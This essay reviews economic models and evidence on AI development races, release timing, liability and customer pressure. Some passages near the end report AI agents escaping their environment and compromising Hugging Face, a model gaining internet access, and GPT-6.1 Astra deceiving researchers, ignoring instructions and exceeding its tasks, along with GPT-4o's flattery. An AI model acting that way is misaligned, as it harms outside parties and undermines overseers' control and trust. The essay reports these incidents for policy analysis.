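Each firm chooses the x that suits it best, given what the others do. If they all choose the same x, no firm can gain by changing it when:

r[V − 2x(V + D)] + Rx[(n − 1)(1 − x)V − nx(V + D)] = 0

In the table, V and D are both 100 and r is 10%. The firms share a pool of resources that would produce AGI at a rate of 1.2 per year if they devoted all of it to speed.

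| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe (x) | Average wait for AGI | Typical firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm had ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 6.1 years | 73 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 3.8 years | 17 | 20.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 3.3 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.6% | 3.1 years | −8 | 27.2% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 3.0 years | −16 | 29.2% |

With four firms, each expects to lose about 6, after discounting, from the race to AGI. They all keep racing because a firm that quit while the other three continued would expect to lose about 19, since it would still suffer from a catastrophe but could no longer win. If none of them raced, they would avoid these losses.

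Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a critical number of firms. That number is three in the example only because the prize (V) and the harm (D) are equal. If the prize were worth twice the harm, it would be four. Nobody has measured the critical number for the real AI industry, and doing so would require putting a value on both AGI and a catastrophe.

A model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) contains the basic race to the bottom. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety, so a team with capability 8 that gives up 3 for safety would lose to a team with capability 7 that gives up 1. The model's "enmity" parameter measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At zero enmity, a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, so the team has no reason to race.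 At full enmity, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Later models, such as the one in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, kept the same trade-off between performance and safety.

In all these models, speed and safety compete for the same resources, which is only partly true in practice. OpenAI's work on making GPT-3 follow instructions led to a much more popular product. When research makes an AI system both safer and more useful, competition could encourage that research.

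### What plentiful capital changes

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected date of AGI forward. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises the risk when it is above. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. Multiplying resources by ten reduces the risk from 21.9% to 20.3% with two firms, but raises it from 28.1% to 29.2% with six.

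This happens in the example because firms care about when AGI arrives as well as who builds it. When there are few firms, they expect to gain from AGI and don't want to wait long. Extra resources let them reach it soon while spending a larger share on safety. When there are many firms, they expect to lose from AGI, so each has some reason to delay it. But if all of them are rich, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does, so each has less reason to hold back.

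Abundant supply is therefore not always harmful. A well-funded developer with one serious rival might use extra chips for safety tests it would otherwise have skipped. But the calculation covers only the risk once AGI arrives, and an earlier arrival can also do harm by giving developers less time to learn about safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

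Investor enthusiasm also adds competitors. The effect on total resources depends on whether new developers take chips from existing ones or add to the supply. Chips were scarce for most of 2026, so new developers got theirs partly at the expense of others, much as in the table. Over a longer period, capital pays for more chips. If each firm in the example had resources of 0.4 regardless of the number of firms, going from three firms to six would raise the risk from 25% to 29% and cut the average wait from 3.3 years to 1.5.

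Investment in a new AI developer can also end up providing computing power to an established competitor, as happened when Anthropic rented xAI's first Colossus data centre.

A large enough prize can make a race more dangerous and also make it look like a better investment. In the example with three firms, doubling the prize, V, raises the risk from 25% to 31%, yet the firms now expect to gain from AGI.

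In Gan's model, the prize for commercial leadership is separate from the value every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. When the prize is a quarter of the industry's total value, three competing developers put 8% of their compute into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 49%. When the prize is half, they put in 50% and the risk is 75%. When it is three quarters, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

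If the value that every developer keeps comes mostly from serving customers, strong current sales should weaken the race, while investors' hopes of a winner-takes-all future should strengthen it. Gan does not draw this conclusion, and Gan's model leaves out the revenue developers earn during the race.

Demand can also create the prize for being first, if the first developer wins customers who stay for years. Being first matters less if customers can easily switch to a later AI model. In Gan's model, halving the effect of an early arrival on the chance of winning reduces research from 50% to 8% of compute. Customers who keep switching to the best AI model may therefore weaken the race for lasting leadership, even though they quickly leave any developer that falls behind.

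Gan's 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their compute on research, which makes the speed of the race an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. If the starting risk is 25%, a common limit on research lowers it to about 4%. Racing is still much more dangerous than the limit, but the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

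### Whether more competitors always add risk

In Gan's model, each developer has its own compute, so adding one does not take chips from the rest. As the number of developers grows from two to three to four, the share of compute they spend on capability research rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These results assume that the industry's total danger depends on how fast developers go, not on how many there are. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

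*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found nearly the opposite. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn also co-developed the model in which more firms increase the risk, so the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about the race.

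In Polborn's model, all players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If this model is closer to the truth, the number of AI developers matters less than the attitude of the most reckless one. Supply push could still increase the danger, because a developer with patient investors could take risks that a company dependent on cautious customers could not.

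### How people behave in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence on whether real people race as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants who each played a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also immediately earned a player more, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them.

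Winning had a catch. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, with this probability:

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development

The maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time therefore faced a 30% chance.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

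The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. When a player's own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 83%, enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development into about 65%. In another version of the analysis, which the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

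The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). For players whose own last move had been unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to make another unsafe move.

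Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a race. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt others too, which gives a selfish player less reason to avoid it. The copying still suggests that one careless entrant in AI could influence developers that started out more careful.

### A race between countries

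Governments, like investors, may support AI in the hope of distant benefits, such as military or economic power, whether or not their citizens are asking for it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development.

The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for the expected harm from riskier AGI. Accelerating alone is worthwhile if:

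(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the left side is 16. The table shows what happens when the harm is below or above 16.

| Countries' choices | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

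When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival. If both keep the normal pace, neither gains by accelerating alone, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. This is a coordination game.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country earns C per round if both keep the normal pace and F if it accelerates alone. If countries stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when:

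((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, restraint is stable if a developer earns at least 0.67 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI is 50%, the developer has to earn at least 6 more. Present earnings therefore have more influence when AGI is far away.

Customer demand would slow the race if customers paid more for careful development, making C exceed F, and speed it up if they paid for whatever was newest, making F exceed C. A developer whose investors cared only about AGI would largely ignore customer demand in either case. The RAND model is about countries, so extending it to companies and their customers is an inference.

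### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it gives up some safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes rivals more likely to race. The paper therefore rejects a common argument for racing, that restraint is pointless because somebody else will build AGI anyway. It describes this position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

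*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its model, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Losing control of the system harms both sides, and that harm can be greater than the benefit of winning.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a country could build superintelligence while its rival paused. It would have an 85% chance of winning W and a 15% chance of suffering a catastrophe that costs D. If a joint pause is worth zero, building alone is tempting only when:

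0.85W > 0.15D

A government should therefore prefer a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. It might still race if it expected its rival to race, but the problem would then be a lack of trust, not the temptation to cheat.

Tan's finding that the shared harm cancels out does not contradict this, because it applies only once a race is under way.

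Some executives say they would accept a pause. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support one if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. These answers don't reveal which game the companies are playing, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a race. The games differ in whether a company would secretly continue after its rivals stopped, and no executive is likely to admit to that in public.

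The answer may also differ between companies and governments. A company can lose at most everything it owns, but a catastrophe could harm the public far more than that. The same race could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for companies and their investors but a coordination game for governments, which have more reason to count harm to citizens. In that case, governments would be better placed than companies to stop it.

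### Fewer entrants, credible commitments and a public project

If more firms make the race more dangerous, governments could allow mergers or make it harder for new developers to start. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But Polborn's result points the other way, and the history of computing suggests that a dominant supplier may have little incentive to change direction. Incumbents would profit from rules that kept competitors out, so they are poor judges of whether such rules are necessary.

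Limiting resources is less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it can sometimes help, but when there are few firms, it may leave them with less to spend on safety. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Capping every developer's chips would be a mistake when there are few firms, though it might help in a crowded market.

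Developers could also commit to going more slowly. According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that if one firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all can be better off. Shared rules could have the same effect, which may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race.

Gan's estimates are less encouraging about one developer slowing down alone. If one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. A smaller cut by one developer can even lead its rivals to speed up if the prize is small compared with what every developer keeps.

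Developers sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August 2026, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But a developer can justify a pause to investors more easily after an embarrassing accident than before one has happened.

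A joint promise works only if the companies can check on each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that learn of each other's decisions too slowly may never stop, even when the danger outweighs the extra profit. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, even if both would have been willing to stop.

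The main agreement between developers so far does not limit how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it has no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it would not slow the race. Even if every developer spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, risk would fall only to 54%, because developers would also speed up their capability research.

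Gan finds that publishing all research results immediately would slow developers as much as a common limit, since nobody could get ahead. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released. The model also takes compute growth as given, but investors might pay for fewer chips if no company could win a lasting lead, which would weaken the supply push behind the race.

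Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a competitor, but UChicago Harris reports that it could encourage private firms to be more careful too. To make much difference, the project would need a realistic chance of reaching AGI first. A government would therefore have to spend nearly as much as the largest developers and keep its project from joining the race.

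## Whether supply-driven firms release too early

A company that builds a model first can still test it before selling it. Whether it does depends largely on how much of any harm it would have to pay for and how much of the market it would lose by releasing second. Investors can add to the pressure to release early, but so can eager customers. A company with plenty of capital can also afford to wait.

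### A single company's choice

Choi and colleagues first model a company with no competitors and two periods in which to sell a product that may be unsafe. If it releases the product immediately, everyone soon learns whether it is safe. The company withdraws an unsafe product after the first period, so the harm happens only once. If it waits, it spends the first period running tests that never reject a safe product but miss some unsafe ones.

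The company's interests match society's when:

(harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit

Consumer surplus is the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay. Suppose a release would cause harm of 100, and the company would face liability of 20 and earn a profit of 10, while consumer surplus would be 10. The uncompensated harm of 80 is four times the company's liability, while consumer surplus only equals its profit, so the company is too eager to release.

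For example, suppose the product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe products and both periods count equally. A safe product benefits society by 20 per period, which is the profit plus the surplus.

company, release now = 2 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 8

company, test first = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.8

society, release now = 2 × 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −2

society, test first = 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 8

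The company releases immediately, although society would be better off if it tested first. The same calculation gives the best choice at other levels of risk.

| Best choice | Chance of being unsafe, for the company | Chance of being unsafe, for society |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Below 38% | Below 20% |
| Test, and release if the tests find nothing | 38% to 71% | 20% to 50% |
| Never release | Above 71% | Above 50% |

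A liability of 50 would lead the company to make the choices that are best for society. A liability of 100, the full harm, would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm while customers kept half the benefit.

Testing also has to be good enough to justify the delay. In this example, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe products are never worth waiting for, even from society's point of view. Release reveals more than such tests do, and the company can still withdraw the product. This result holds only if withdrawing the product ends the harm.

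### When rivals rush and when they wait

Choi and colleagues then add a second company. If both release at the same time, they split the market. If one releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other arrives.

Suppose tests are perfect, each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 50% chance that both products are safe. With the same profit and liability as before, a company that releases alone without testing expects to lose 2 in the first period. The table shows what each company expects to earn over both periods.

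| Companies' choices | If the first mover keeps 80% of the market | If the first mover keeps 95% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 3.5 each | 3.5 each |
| Only one releases now | 3 for that company, 2 for the other | 3.75 for that company, 1.25 for the other |
| Both release now | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |

When the first mover keeps 95%, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 2.5 when it could have had 3.5. When the first mover keeps 80%, each company prefers to test if its rival tests, but to release if its rival releases. Choi and colleagues call a rush in this second case a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first mover kept less than 70%, neither company would rush. Using the earlier figures for harm and surplus, society gains 14 if both companies test and loses 14 if both release immediately.

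Two companies are more likely to rush their releases if their products are similar. Being first gives a company a lasting advantage only if both products are safe, since an unsafe one leaves the market. Products built with the same methods tend to be safe or unsafe together. If each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, the chance that both are safe is 36% if the risks are independent and 60% if they are perfectly correlated.

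But similarity can also make companies wait, because a rival's launch then reveals whether their own product is safe. Suppose the risks are identical at 42%, tests catch 80% of unsafe products and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. Each company would earn 1.6 if both released now and 1.4 if both waited. If only one released, it would earn 0.9 and the company that waited would earn 2.3. Neither wants to go first, so both wait. They earn less than if both had released, but society is better off if the harm is 100.

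A rush requires a lasting first-mover advantage, and it is unclear how large that advantage is in AI. Besides user data and switching costs, Choi and colleagues mention another possible source of advantage, which is that a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. This benefit doesn't require a release, so it encourages developers to race to finish first more than to sell first. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data helps less when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops improving the product.

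Frontier models lose market share quickly on OpenRouter, which also suggests that being first brings no lasting advantage there. Because customers switch quickly, a firm that delays a release still loses business, but it can win the customers back with a later release.

### Investors' deadlines and customers' demand

Choi and colleagues do not distinguish between companies that depend on investors and companies that depend on customers. Extending their example suggests that dependence on either group can lead a company to release early. In the example, a company that releases an untested product loses 2 on average in the first period. If investors offered funding worth 3 to a company that released immediately, and nothing to one that released later, even a company without rivals would release immediately.

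Strong demand can have the same effect. If profit doubles to 20 and liability stays at 20, the untested release gains 4 in the first period instead of losing 2. The value of being first also doubles.

Releasing a model early doesn't recover the money already spent on training it, so that spending is a weaker reason to hurry than it seems. The same is true of chip rent the company must pay either way, unless it would run out of money before it finishes testing. Supply-driven development is therefore most likely to cause early release when a company has spent heavily and needs a successful launch to raise more. Patient investors remove that deadline, but they may also care more about a lasting market lead, which makes being first more valuable.

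### Gradual release and learning

A developer can also release a model to a limited group and learn from what happens. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that chooses the size of this group. Its chance of learning about the harm is:

(users in the trial ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

Here α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and a trial with a million users is certain to reveal the harm, a trial with 10,000 has a 10% chance of revealing it, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Smaller trials therefore have a higher chance of revealing the harm per person exposed. The developer still tends to include more people than society would want, because it ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic about the risk.

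Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often doubted that a company would restrict its own product in order to learn about dangers to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, a limited release of its Claude Mythos model.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their numerical example, half of the industries that adopt the technology cannot go back to the old one. The chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one does happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, so more industries can safely adopt.

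The best path in this example takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. Delaying adoption also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits are far in the future. By comparison, a quarter of American businesses use AI four years after ChatGPT's release.

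These long waits depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few people use the technology. Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, because people then discover problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

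The disagreement is therefore partly about the kind of harm. GPT-4o's flattery, which was discovered in use and was easy to withdraw, fits Gans's argument. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, fits Acemoglu and Lensman's better. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that OpenAI postponed such a model a week before its planned launch to run more safety tests. A developer can also learn about some dangers, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks, without releasing the model.

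### What developers have done

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, down from months for earlier models. This fits the worry about early release, but time is an imperfect measure of how thorough testing is. AiNews reports that OpenAI was expanding its automated tests because it was updating models more often, and many updates no longer needed a major new training run. A few days of automated tests might reveal as much as weeks of manual work, or might miss problems that a patient expert would find.

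OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also made its standards depend partly on competitors. AiNews quotes OpenAI as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promised to make rigorous checks first. The clause resembles the race driven by fear of missing out, since one careless release could make another developer less careful. It does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a requirement for this reason.

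Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly over concerns about safety, also faces pressure. Choi and colleagues quote the February 2026 resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher there, who wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the quoted passage, Sharma does not say whether the pressure came from investors, customers or rivals.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold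 for cyberattack skills.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay. The monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work.

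OpenAI later said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

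Customer demand could explain the decision to shelve the model, because a business would not want an agent that lies or ignores instructions. It is less likely to explain the August pause, since Hugging Face was an outsider and the main danger was to other potential victims of cyberattacks. Staff may have had some influence on the pause. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a statement in favour of slowing down.

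Investors' money may have made it easier for OpenAI to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company had enough cash to survive a delay of a few weeks. This is evidence against a simple link between supply-driven development and early release. A company that needed October's sales to pay for its rented chips might have released the model anyway.

These cases do not show that OpenAI would accept a long delay. Gangwar notes that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, and lists market pressure among the things that will determine how long the caution lasts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which is different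 from a fixed delay. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI accepts a long delay while a rival is winning customers.

Choi and colleagues treat testing as harmless in their model, but in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents harmed another company during internal work. A developer that delays a release can therefore still put outsiders at risk.

### Liability and review before release

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes liability as the main way to regulate AI, divided between developers and the businesses that use their models. This would work for the single company in the first example, which behaves as society would want if its liability rises from 20 to 50. But to set the right amount, a court or government would need to estimate the harm, the profit and the benefit to customers.

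Victims must also be able to show who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that places a harmful order after reading a seller's web page. The seller, the software that found the page, the model, and the business that let the agent place orders may all have contributed, and a court cannot divide the blame among them without a record of each step.

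Guerreiro and colleagues identify two further problems with liability. A developer that is certain its model is harmless expects to pay nothing, so liability does not make it more careful. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so if it had only 30, a liability of 50 would deter it no more than a liability of 30.

Even the right level of liability may not stop rivals from rushing to release. Suppose liability is 50, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the chance that both are safe is 72%. With perfect tests, an untested release loses 2 on average in the first period. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, being first is worth about 2.2, so both companies release even though waiting would be better for society. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers alternatives and reduce the first-mover advantage. But developers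 can't recall such models, which could create another risk.

Review before release deals with the rush more directly. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the number of users while the danger is uncertain, then use the results to approve or withdraw the model. The regulator can do this without knowing how optimistic the developer is. But Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs about the danger, so the regulator would block useful products if it overestimated the danger and approve harmful ones if it underestimated it.

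The conclusion also depends on the details of the model. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found that neither approval nor liability was enough alone, and recommended compulsory trials together with liability, provided that trials were cheap. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose letting low-risk industries adopt AI freely while making those with the greatest potential for harm wait.

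A review that starts at release would come too late for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to Californian and European law, covers the company's released models and some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight.

Companies may gain from compulsory testing. In the example where the first mover keeps 80% of the market, a rule that made both companies test would raise each company's expected earnings from 2.5 to 3.5. If the rule applied to only one company and its foreign rival released immediately, the regulated company would earn 2 and the rival 3. Choi and colleagues therefore think that avoiding a global race to the bottom may require cooperation between countries, particularly the United States and China.

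## Whether customers make AI products safer

Customers probably make AI products more reliable for themselves, but they put much less pressure on developers to fix faults that customers can't see or to prevent harm to other people. This pressure works only if buyers notice a fault, care about it and can leave. Losing them must also cost the seller more than fixing the fault, which is less likely if the seller is funded mainly by investors.

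### How future sales discipline a seller

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court enforced. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy. If a company cheats one buyer, all the others find out and nobody buys from it again.

Even this is not enough to keep sellers honest. A seller whose price only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat. It keeps its promise only if:

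value of future profits from honest sales > one-time gain from cheating

Buyers must therefore pay more than an honest seller needs to break even. Klein and Leffler add that spending a company can't recover if it leaves the business also helps keep it honest. A developer that loses its customers can rent its chips to somebody else, but it can't recover the cost of training a model that nobody trusts.

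The same reasoning applies to a safety fault. If some customers leave for good, the developer loses:

share who leave × yearly profit from customers ÷ interest rate

Profit here means what customers pay minus the cost of running the models for them. Suppose two developers each have $4 billion a year to spend on research, the interest rate is 10%, and a fault would drive away a tenth of their customers.

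| | Developer funded mostly by customers | Developer funded mostly by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from customers | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly money from investors | $1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Cost of losing a tenth of customers | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of fixing the fault | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Only the developer that depends on customers gains by fixing the fault. Klein and Leffler do not discuss this case, so the comparison is an inference from their argument. It also assumes that investors ignore the loss of customers. If investors cut their funding by more than $0.5 billion in total in response, the other developer would fix the fault too. Investors who expect to profit from ordinary sales would probably do this, while those hoping for AGI might not.

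Anthropic has a lot to lose by this measure, since its customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. If cheap open models forced its prices down towards that cost, the company would have less reason to protect its reputation.

Real customers also share information less well than those in the model, which makes cheating more profitable. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Of those who used Anthropic's Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. If Zou is right, a good or bad experience spreads slowly beyond those who have it.

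Many of these users can leave an assistant fairly easily, since about 43% already use different ones for different tasks. But an assistant accumulates a user's past conversations, preferences and files, which makes it harder to replace.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 began when customer feedback influenced the model's training too directly. OpenAI trains a model like this one by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main part of the score, which had kept flattery in check.

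OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. None of its tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. The only warning sign was that some testers had doubts, and the company trusted the good results of a user trial instead.

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. It acted before many customers could have left, so the threat of losing them, or embarrassment, was apparently enough to make it respond.

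OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when users' first impressions in trials are good.

But customers do not necessarily want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a version instructed to be more flattering, and some used no chatbot.

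The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported what the person was leaning towards. For the more flattering version, the gap was 59 points. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and they were less keen to use it again, although this last result was only weakly significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that models were becoming more flattering. They suggest that models may already offer about as much validation as users like. If so, customers limit flattery but give developers little reason to remove it.

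The flattery did less harm than experts had predicted. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected AI advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. But the ordinary chatbot brought those people's choices closer together, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Few of these decisions resemble a quarrel with a friend, though, where flattery may well do more harm.

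### Guesses that users cannot detect

A wrong answer can look just as convincing as a right one, and someone who could tell them apart might not have needed to ask. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model failed to answer correctly

The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

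These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so how often it is wrong overall also depends on how much it knows. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 12% of questions. A model that knows only 60% but guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong less than 2% of the time. The second model also leaves far more questions unanswered, and some customers may prefer a guess to no answer.

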